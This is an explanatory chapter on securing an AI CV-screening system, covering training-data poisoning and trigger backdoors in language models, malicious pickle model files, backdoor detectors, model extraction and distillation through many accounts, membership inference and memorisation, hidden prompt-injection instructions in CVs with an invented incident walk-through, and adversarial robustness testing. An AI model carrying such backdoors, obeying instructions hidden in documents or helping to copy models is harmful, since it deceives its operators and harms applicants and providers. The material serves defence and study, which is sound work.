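The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data.

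With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with only 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of the training data fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the attack was no weaker. Within the range of sizes tested, attacking a larger model did not take more poisoned documents.

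Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained one model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and another, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to switch from English to German when it saw one. The language switch worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A screening company that fine-tunes on 20,000 old applications should therefore not rely heavily on the size of its dataset for protection.

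During the initial training, Souly and colleagues planted gibberish and a change of language, behaviours that were easy to measure and not very dangerous. They did not show that a backdoor would survive realistic safety training, and in their small test, further training on the desired behaviour almost eliminated the German trigger. They also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

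Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful planted behaviour, which was running a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's website. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a computer. One trigger was a row of ten rare characters. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's computers.

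The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare characters, it rose from 2.1% to 10.5%. The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as in a note about a software fix. Sample conversations showing the behaviour were far less effective (3.2% against 92.7% for the file-path trigger in the largest model) and are easier for a filter to recognise.

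A share of 0.1% corresponded to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents, the rare characters still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger at such low levels. They also used the same amount of training text for every model size, so their results don't show whether the number of documents needed for harmful commands stays constant as datasets grow.

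It is also unclear whether poison survives better in larger or smaller models. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over a rival, with no trigger. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million retained less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, who used a secret trigger, found the opposite trend. This may be because ordinary training examples can correct a general preference but may never contain the trigger. For the screening company, a planted preference for one college is closer to the first case, and a code phrase that secures an interview is closer to the second.

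### Poison in hiring decisions and recruiter feedback

Suppose someone with access to the company's 20,000 old applications adds the words "Northgate Fellowship", an invented award, to 60 of them and marks them all "invite". Honest applicants never mention the award, so it doesn't appear in the test data, and the measured accuracy stays at 92%. An accomplice who lists the award a year later goes to the top of the ranking.

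Untargeted corruption of training data is easier to notice than a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training text without aiming at any particular behaviour, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in error, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. An ordinary test can detect this decline, whereas the backdoored models of Hu and colleagues did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size).

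After fine-tuning the model on past decisions, the company adjusts it with feedback from recruiters, who choose the better of two assessments. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on both stages. Their trigger, the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games", was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests.

Researchers first poisoned 0.5% of the fine-tuning examples that taught the model to refuse, or about 22 of 4,500. After clean preference training, the trigger almost never worked. When they poisoned only the preference data, they had to poison 2% of it to reach full success in the smallest model they tested. But poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning examples and up to 1% of the preference data together brought the success rate close to 100%. With another method of preference training, neither attack achieved much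 alone, even with 5% of the preferences poisoned, but the combination worked.

Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the false reassurance that comes from testing each stage alone. They tested refusals, so their results may not hold for hiring verdicts. Still, the company would be unwise to approve its old decisions and its recruiter feedback separately without testing the finished model, because one dishonest employee could have access to both sources.

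### What records, hashes and signatures show

A *provenance record* lists where a data item came from, when the company obtained it and who has changed it since. It doesn't prevent poisoning, but it makes a later search for poisoned data much shorter. For public web data, ETSI recommends recording at least the source and the time of collection, because developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

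A *cryptographic hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents. For a toy version, add up the positions of the letters in the alphabet. The verdict "reject" gives 18 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 3 + 20 = 61. If someone later changes it to "invite", the sum is 79, and the mismatch exposes the change. But suppose a dishonest recruiter wrote "invite" in the first place. The company then stores 79, and every later check matches. The hash shows that the file is unchanged since the company calculated it, and nothing about whether the verdict was honest. (Real hashes are much longer, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one, which is easy with the toy version.)

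Hash checks also discard usable data when harmless changes are common. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of an image dataset with the versions online in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million pictures to exclude what may have been a handful of malicious ones. This is less of a problem for the screening company, because nobody has a good reason to edit a closed application.

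If a criminal breaks into the model firm's website, they can replace both the model and the hash published beside it. A *digital signature* guards against this. The firm creates it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The company must get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, and the signature gives no protection if a thief has the secret key. An honest firm can sign a model without knowing it is poisoned. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so the company needs to sign its own version before sending it to employers.

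### Code inside a model file

Some model files can do harm before the model processes any CVs. Files in pickle, a Python storage format, can include instructions that run when someone opens them. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. Opening either one gave an outsider remote control of the computer. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual way and put the malicious code at the start, so it ran before the damaged remainder caused an error. The site's scanner had flagged neither file. Hugging Face removed both within a day of the report, and ReversingLabs thought they were probably a trial of the technique. A hash check would not have detected the problem, because the files were already malicious when they arrived.

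Safer formats, such as safetensors, store only the parameters and a short description of them, so the files contain no code to run. They remove this danger with almost no downside, but they do not protect against poisoned parameters, which are numbers and can be stored in these formats like any others.

A *bill of materials* lists everything that went into a release: the base model, the datasets, the software libraries, and the version and hash of each. If the model firm announces that version 4.1 of its model is faulty, the screening company can look up which customers have a release built on it. The list is limited to what suppliers disclose, which may well exclude the licensed model's training data.

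### Filters and detectors

Filtering the data before training forces an attacker to plant more documents. If an attack needs 250 documents to get through and a filter removes 95% of those planted, the attacker has to plant 5,000, which may not be hard with automated accounts. Graf and colleagues also tried having a model rewrite the documents before training. This removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived.

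The company's own dataset is small enough to check more carefully. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the 60 Northgate records and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones (illustrative figures). It flags 54 poisoned records and about 200 honest ones, which take a recruiter about 25 hours to review at six minutes each. It misses six poisoned records. Judging by the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues, six may well be too few for a working trigger, so even an imperfect filter can be worth having. The company should not simply delete everything the filter flags, because many of the 200 honest applicants will have unusual careers, and without their records the model would learn less about such people.

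Inspecting the finished model is harder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of several years of work on the problem by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. One approach looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but is much less effective on large models. The other approach works backwards from the model to find the trigger. It was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, but needs a great deal of computing. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Models also learn exploitable shortcuts without any attacker, so a positive result doesn't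 prove sabotage.

Newer detectors are built for language models. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* has a model generate text, which may reproduce memorised pieces of the poisoned training data, and then looks for recurring strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It is mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a case where the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts generated by the suspect model was related to it. The experiment tested only the text-generation step, not the whole scanner, but the scanner depends on that step.

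Other researchers look at a model's internal activity while it runs. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), certain internal features distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, and the features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour it set off. The screening company would not know the trigger, and it would have no access to the model's internal activity if the supplier offers the model only as an online service.

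*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself triggered the misbehavior. Such a model could pass every test on the day of the download and misbehave only after the company had fine-tuned it. The company therefore has to test its own fine-tuned version as well as the one it licensed.

### Retraining from a clean copy

When the company finds poisoned data, it could continue training the existing model on clean data, which sometimes works. In one of the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100,000 further clean examples reduced the trigger's success almost to zero. But Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, which would explain why a little poisoned data in the next stage brought it back. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

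It is safer to discard the fine-tuned model and fine-tune the licensed one again on clean records. This removes whatever the model learned from the bad records, but not any poisoning in the licensed model itself. Only the model firm could retrain the licensed model from scratch, at far greater expense, so the screening company's practical remedy would be to change supplier.

The company may spend most of its effort working out which of its own records are clean. If it discovers the Northgate records in October and its last trustworthy copy dates from January, it can discard nine months of data or recheck the 6,000 records added or changed since then, which takes 600 hours at six minutes each. If the provenance log shows that all 60 bad records came from one account that handled 400 in total, rechecking takes only 40 hours, provided the culprit didn't use other accounts. The company then has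 to measure accuracy again and look for the trigger in the new model. In the meantime, it may need an emergency rollback for employers still using the poisoned model.

### New data after release

Each time the company retrains the model on recent applications and feedback, outsiders get another chance to poison it. Applicants have less control than the attackers in most of these studies, because they write the CV but a recruiter labels it. They may be able to get round this by submitting, for example, 90 excellent fake CVs that all mention the Northgate Fellowship. Honest recruiters would mark most of them "invite", and the model might learn to associate the award with success. After the next retraining, the attacker sends a weak CV that mentions the same award. Carlini and colleagues simulated a similar attack, in which they could not change the captions and so chose pictures whose captions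 already suited them.

The fake candidates would have to avoid interviews, so a simple defence is to keep each application out of the training data until the person has attended an interview and proved their identity. The model would then learn more slowly, and only from people the employer invited, unless the company also verified a sample of those it rejected. A waiting period also allows time to catch bad data. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding back a copy of Wikipedia for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch in time from 50% to 90%.

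Recruiter feedback needs its own limits, such as a maximum share of the training data from any one account, so that an attacker with a single stolen password cannot supply most of it. ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The company could also run the old and new models on the same few hundred CVs before each release and examine every applicant whose score has changed sharply. To look for code phrases, it could add each phrase that became more common in the latest data to some mediocre CVs and see whether the scores jump. This would catch "Northgate Fellowship", but probably not a writing style used as a trigger.

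## Protecting the model in service

Once employers are using the screening system, anyone with a login can learn about its model without breaking into anything, by sending it CVs and comparing the answers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, outsiders began extracting the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models, the internal record of how a model works through a task, in July 2026. They manipulated interactions with the models and did not break encryption or compromise a database. An outsider might want to copy the screening model, find out whether a certain person once applied, or recover the text of an old application.

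### Copying a model through its answers

In *model extraction*, an attacker reconstructs all or part of a model from its answers. The simplest method is to collect many answers and train another model to imitate them. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and Parikh, 2019) showed that language-processing models can be copied this way, even with random strings of words as queries. A few hundred dollars' worth of queries produced a copy that performed only slightly worse than the original.

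An imitation has its own parameters, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered some of the originals. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a number called a logit. Its final layer calculates the whole list of logits from a much shorter list of internal numbers:

z = W·g(p),

where p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of h internal numbers, W is the table of parameters in the final layer, and z is the list of logits. The list z may have 32,000 entries, but they all depend on the same h numbers. After h sufficiently different prompts, every further list is therefore a combination of the earlier ones. An attacker who keeps sending prompts until this happens has found h, and can then calculate W, apart from a change of coordinates.

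Commercial services did not return full lists of logits, so the researchers first had to reconstruct them from more limited outputs. They recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they measured only the hidden dimension, h, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. The final layer is a small part of a model and is not enough to run a copy.

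More recent campaigns have relied on imitation, on a far larger scale. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers is called *distillation*, and companies often do it legitimately with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A CV scorer is a less valuable target, but probably easier to copy because it does only one job. A cheat with a private copy could test thousands of versions of a CV and submit only the best one, so the real system would receive a single, ordinary-looking application.

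### Identifying people in the training data

*Membership inference* relies on a model predicting text it trained on better than other text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss is −log p, which is low when p is high. The attacker compares the fine-tuned model's loss on a CV with the original model's loss on the same CV. In one experiment in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning reduced the average loss per token by 0.393 for training texts and by 0.331 for similar texts outside the training data.

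That gap is small and a few unusual words can hide it, so Chen and colleagues compared short stretches of text and counted how many suggested that the text was in the training data. Averaged over eleven datasets, their method found 14.6% of training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) got the strongest result, in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, by training a small classifier to recognise the traces that fine-tuning leaves. On transformers (the usual type of model) that it had not seen before, the classifier found 37.5% of training texts, again wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

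How much an attacker learns from this depends on what share of the people tested were in the training data. Suppose an employer suspects its staff of looking for other jobs and tests their CVs against a rival's screening model. If 200 of 1,000 employees had applied and were in the training data, the attack correctly flags 75 and wrongly flags 8. If only 20 of 10,000 had, it correctly flags about 8 and wrongly flags about 100, so most of the employees flagged are innocent but may still be harmed if the employer believes the result.

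The evidence is much weaker for the datasets used in a model's initial training. Some earlier studies reported high success rates on this data, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* why those rates were inflated. One popular test compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. Because the writing had changed, a simple word-counting program with no access to the model could tell them apart, catching 94.7% of the older articles at a 5% error rate. Wang and colleagues instead took saved versions of models from partway through training and compared random samples of the texts a model had already been trained on with random samples of those still to come. Because the texts came in shuffled order, the two groups did not differ systematically in style or date. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published attacks did significantly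 better than chance overall.

An attack that needs much more computation does somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models for comparison. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training text above a random text not used in training, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, but for one small model it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, so the screening company should plan for the results on fine-tuned models.

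### Recovering training text

A model can also reproduce passages it has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training text and checks whether it continues with the next 50. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early attacks recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive, and that later studies found more memorisation in larger models and for repeated text.

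Commercial safeguards have not stopped models from reproducing their training data. Ahmed (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, by a measure that counts long, nearly exact matches. Neither extraction required a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), although extraction from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did. A bestseller probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in part, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much of a CV could be recovered if it appears only once. They are a slightly better guide for a CV sent almost unchanged to 15 employers, because the training data may contain several near-identical copies.

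### Access, query limits and less detailed answers

The first defence is ordinary access control, since someone who can copy the model file doesn't need to attack it through queries. If the company hosts the service, it can keep the file on its own servers. If employers run the software themselves, they hold the file, and query limits and central logs no longer restrain a dishonest employer. ETSI also requires developers to keep non-public training data only in separate training and development environments, so the live service should not contain the old applications used for fine-tuning.

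For services that customers reach through an API (an interface for other software), ETSI requires controls against attacks and gives query limits as an example. If an attacker needs N answers and has a accounts, each limited to q queries a day, the attack takes

N / (a × q) days.

Suppose making a good copy of the screening model takes 100,000 scored CVs and each account is limited to 200 a day. One account would need 500 days, by which time the company has probably replaced the model. Using 25 accounts would cut the time to 20 days, and using 500 would cut it to one day.

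Attackers use many accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that operators linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, so a daily limit of 200 would not have stopped a typical account. Banning accounts one at a time doesn't help much either, because the networks Anthropic observed replaced each banned account with a new one.

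The limit should therefore apply to each employer, however many logins it has, and allow for a rush of applications on a closing date. The company signs contracts with its customers, so it can check who they are more easily than the provider of a public chatbot can. It can also look for the signs Anthropic found across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of nearly identical prompts. These measures do little against membership inference, which may need only a few queries about one person.

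Less detailed answers help more there. The attacks on fine-tuned models by Chen and colleagues and Ilić and colleagues need the loss or logits for each token, which some standard serving software can return on request. The screening company should switch that option off, because no recruiter needs it. It could also round scores to the nearest ten. A score with 11 possible values carries about half as much information as one with 101, so copying the model should take more queries. Recruiters could no longer tell a 71 from a 74, but that difference may mean very little. Rounding slows attackers but doesn't stop them, and some membership attacks use only the final answer.

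Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut distillers' data harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. The estimate is Anthropic's own and presumably covers only the extraction it can detect.

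In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) advise AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. This would be a bad idea in recruitment, because if the suspicion is wrong, a real applicant gets a false score and nobody tells the recruiter. The company should block or delay the suspicious account instead.

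### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the model can reveal about any one record, even to someone who has the model file. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so training without that record would be almost as likely to produce the same model.

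The definition limits how well membership inference can work. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of flagging a particular applicant when their record is not in the data. If the record is in the data, the chance is at most e^ε × 1% (ignoring δ), which is 2.7% when ε is 1 and 55% when ε is 4. A guarantee with an ε of 4 therefore does not rule out the 37.5% that Ilić and colleagues achieved, though a real attack may fall well short of the limit. The guarantee is also weaker for people with several records. For someone who applied three times, an ε of 1 becomes 3, and the limit rises to 20%.

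Developers usually obtain the guarantee by capping the influence of each record on each training step and adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. The effect is easiest to see in a published count, such as the number of past applicants with a certain qualification. For an ε of 0.1, a standard method adds noise that shifts the count up or down by an average of 1/ε = 10. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 5,000, but it makes a count of 12 almost useless.

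Noise may barely affect a model's judgment of common careers but prevent it from learning from a few foreign qualifications. Accuracy might fall from 92% to 89% overall and to 80% for applicants with those qualifications (illustrative figures), below the 88% minimum the company promised for every group. A dataset of 20,000 applications is fairly small for this technique, and more records would reduce the effect of the noise. Before fine-tuning, the company has to decide whether to use the technique. It would not protect the licensed model's original training data or the CVs in the live database, or stop anyone from copying the model.

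### What to log, and for how long

If somebody attacks the system anyway, investigators need to reconstruct what it did from the logs that ETSI requires. For each score, the company should be able to find:

- the time, the account and the employer
- the versions of the model, its instructions, the parser and the filters, with their settings
- the file received and the text the parser extracted from it
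- the model's answer, any action the system took, and the recruiter's decision

The system also has to record changes to permissions and settings, and send its logs to storage that its own accounts cannot alter. Without version numbers in the logs, investigators could have the suspicious CV and still be unable to reproduce its score.

A complete log also holds applicants' personal data, which gives thieves a second database to target. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. However, EU data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it.

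The company can reduce the conflict by logging a reference to each CV instead of another copy. The reference should be random or depend on a secret key, because anyone can calculate an ordinary hash of a known CV and look for it in the log. But if the employer deletes the CV after six months and discovers the attack in the seventh, the reference will no longer lead to a CV. A reasonable compromise is to keep any extracted text that a human reader would not have seen, encrypted and without the applicant's name, for longer than the rest. This preserves hidden instructions, which investigators will most likely need, but not evidence of fraud in the visible text.

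### An incident in the screening system

Applicants already hide instructions in CVs. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examines such attacks in de-identified CVs. In this invented case, the company hosts the service and has just introduced release 8, with a new model and parser. Two weeks later, a recruiter reports a candidate who scored 96 without relevant experience. The logs show the same hidden sentence in 31 CVs sent to three employers.

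| Step | Provider (the screening company) | Deployer (the employer) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Searches the logs of all its customers | Reports the strange score |
| Containment | Stops release 8 from scoring, and preserves the logs | Holds all invitations, and has recruiters read new applications |
| Return to a known good state | Restores release 7 and runs the 31 CVs through it | Checks its own settings and connections |
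| Notification | Warns every employer that used release 8 | Informs affected applicants |
| Repair | Corrects the parser and, if necessary, the model | Reconsiders displaced applicants |
| Retest | Tests the complete new release | Tests it in its own set-up before using it |

During containment, the employer shouldn't automatically reject the 31 applicants, because a CV-writing service may have inserted the sentence without telling its clients. Recruiters can read the visible text of each CV and ask the applicants about the hidden sentence.

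A known good state has to include the whole release. If the company restored the old model but kept the new parser, it would be running a combination that nobody had tested. Release 7 may also be vulnerable. If 4 of the 31 hidden instructions also work on it, the company needs extra checks until the repair is ready. If the cause were poisoned training data, the company would have to restore a release from before the poisoning.

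The law requires some notifications. Under EU data protection law, the organisation responsible for the data, here presumably the employer, has 72 hours to notify the authority of a personal data breach that is likely to put people at risk. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days, and Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies one to inform the provider immediately. It is doubtful that 31 manipulated scores amount to a serious incident, because the definition covers severe harm and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident is wider and includes events that could have compromised the system, so under it the company would also record hidden instructions that failed.

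The company can begin the repair with the software around the model. *ResumeShield* (2026) points out that a hidden instruction must survive text extraction yet stay invisible on the page. The company could therefore compare the extracted text with what a person would see. *ResumeShield* removes hidden structures, normalises unusual character encodings, neutralises instructions and marks the remaining text as data. None of this requires retraining the model, so the company can release the repair within days.

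Up to this point, the work resembles an ordinary software patch. But the new model may also be more likely than the old one to follow instructions in CVs, and retraining, unlike a correction to the parser, could change any score. Suppose the company runs 2,000 ordinary CVs, none with hidden instructions, through both models and 60 verdicts differ. Someone has to find out who those 60 people are and whether the new verdicts are better. The company should therefore repeat its security tests and, as ETSI also recommends, help operators evaluate the change, for example by giving them early access.

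Restoring software doesn't undo decisions either. The company can rescore every application from the two weeks and identify the people the 31 displaced, but a corrected score does little for them if an employer has already filled the job.

### When a stranger finds the weakness

An outside researcher may discover such a trick before any employer notices. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues set a good example of disclosure. They informed every service they knew to be vulnerable, got OpenAI's approval before extracting the parameters, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

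In its policy, the screening company should name a contact, promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and offer a test account with invented vacancies, so that experiments don't displace real applicants. It also has to agree with researchers on when they may publish. A few weeks may be enough to correct a parser but not to retrain a model, particularly if the fault is in the licensed model, which only its supplier can correct. Meanwhile, the company can warn employers and limit what the system does.

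### Withdrawing the system

When the company retires the system, it should revoke logins, disconnect the email account and delete the data it no longer needs. ETSI also requires secure disposal when a developer or operator transfers a model or its training data to another organisation, because the transfer can pass on security problems.

Deleting the 20,000 old applications does not remove what the model learned from them, because the fine-tuned parameters remain. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument that if a model can reproduce memorised text, the text must be in its parameters, since "There is nowhere else it could be." Anyone with a copy of the fine-tuned model could still test whether a person had applied, even after the company erased every CV.

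The company therefore also has to delete every fine-tuned version, including copies in backups and at employers, and the vectors calculated from CVs. For encrypted backups, destroying the key is enough if no other copy of the key exists. Any newer model built from the old one, or trained on its answers, may contain some of the same information. The licensed model was not trained on the applications, so the company can keep using it if the licence allows.

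Removing one applicant's record from a model that stays in service is harder. The reliable method is to fine-tune the licensed model again without that record. Faster "unlearning" methods adjust the existing parameters, and developers often check them with membership inference, an attack that infers whether a record was in the training data. But an attack that is no better than chance will find nothing whether or not the unlearning worked.

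The company may also have reasons not to delete everything at once. A rejected applicant might challenge a decision in court, and nobody can reproduce the score without the model that gave it. The company can keep one encrypted copy offline until the deadline for such claims has passed, and make a named person responsible for destroying it.

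## Testing performance under attack

The 92% accuracy in the screening system's instructions for use comes from applications that nobody had manipulated. Accuracy could be much lower if applicants reword their CVs until they score well or hide instructions in them. The company can measure the effect only by attacking its own system, and the result depends heavily on what it lets the testers know, change and try.

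### From threat model to test plan

Before anyone sees a result, the test plan has to specify what the attacker knows, which changes to the input are allowed, how many attempts the attacker gets, what to measure, and which result counts as a pass.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists what a developer might reveal to an attacker or keep secret, including the model's architecture and parameters, the training method and data, any randomness in the defence, and whether outsiders can send the model queries. In a *white-box* test the attacker has all the details of the model, and in a *black-box* test the attacker sees only its answers. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training method and the ability to send queries.

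The company should assume a well-informed attacker, as in its threat model, so it should give its testers all the information and access it has. If it can use the licensed model only as an online service, it cannot run a full white-box test and should say so next to the results.

The permitted changes are easier to define for images than for CVs. Researchers often let the attacker alter every pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which people can hardly see. A CV has no natural equivalent, because one added word can change its meaning while a new layout doesn't. The company can instead list the kinds of change it will test, such as rewording sentences, adding invisible text or copying phrases from the job advertisement. These changes must not affect which verdict is correct. If a tester adds a nursing degree that the applicant doesn't have, the score should rise, and the employer has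 to catch the false claim by checking certificates.

Athalye and colleagues see no point in artificially limiting an attacker's computing power, since a defence does not become more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. A test can, however, reflect limits that the system itself enforces. If applicants can apply only once for each vacancy, the test can count only one submission per vacancy, but the testers should have as long as they like to prepare it on a copy of the system.

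### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each within stated limits. For n test inputs x₁ to xₙ with right answers y₁ to yₙ, it is

(1/n) × Σᵢ min [f(x′) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all x′ in P(xᵢ).

P(xᵢ) is the set of permitted versions of an input, including the unchanged one, and f(x′) is the model's answer to one of them. The bracket equals 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an input counts as correct only if the model gets every permitted version right. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed ordinary accuracy. Nobody can try every version of a CV, and an attack may miss a weakness, so the robust accuracy measured on a given test set is an upper limit on the true figure.

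Because the definition takes the worst case for each input, Athalye and colleagues recommend combining attacks input by input. Suppose the system is right about 92 of 100 unaltered applications, rewording makes it wrong on 12 of those, and invisible text makes it wrong on 10. A company that reports only its strongest attack would claim a robust accuracy of 80%. But if four applications are vulnerable to both attacks, an attacker who picks the better method for each application succeeds on 18, and robust accuracy is 74%.

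Many language-model systems have no single right answer to compare outputs with, so testers use the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. An attacker of the screening system might try to lift an unsuitable applicant above the interview threshold, or to make the system send out someone else's data. Each goal needs its own rate, because an average of the two would mean very little.

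The attack success rate also needs a stated denominator. In the example above, the attacks succeed on 18 of the 92 applications that the system first got right, or about 20%. Robust accuracy is 74%, not 80%, because it is measured over all 100 applications, including the eight original errors. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns readers about this difference because it compares an attack success rate based on correctly classified inputs with an accuracy figure based on all inputs.

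Repeated attempts also matter, because a language model may answer the same input differently each time. If a hidden instruction works on 5% of tries and the attacker has 20 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in an image classifier with random components. The classifier misclassified even unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until it made a mistake.

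### How one model scored 80%, 67% and 30%

A defence called thermometer encoding shows how much the assumptions matter. It replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs. In all three tests below, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.031.

The developers' own white-box attack on thermometer encoding left the model with an accuracy of 80%. Images they had designed to fool a different model, without using any details of this one, reduced it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then wrote an attack specifically for this defence that reduced accuracy to 30%. In their tests, a model with adversarial training but no thermometer encoding kept 47%, so the defence had apparently made the model more vulnerable.

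The first two results already showed that the white-box attack was weak, because it did worse than the black-box attack. An attacker who knows everything about a model can do whatever a less informed attacker can, so the white-box attack should have done at least as well.

### Why weak tests flatter a defence

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the images that fool the model. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail to find those images, and the developers report a high score. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the threat models the developers had chosen.

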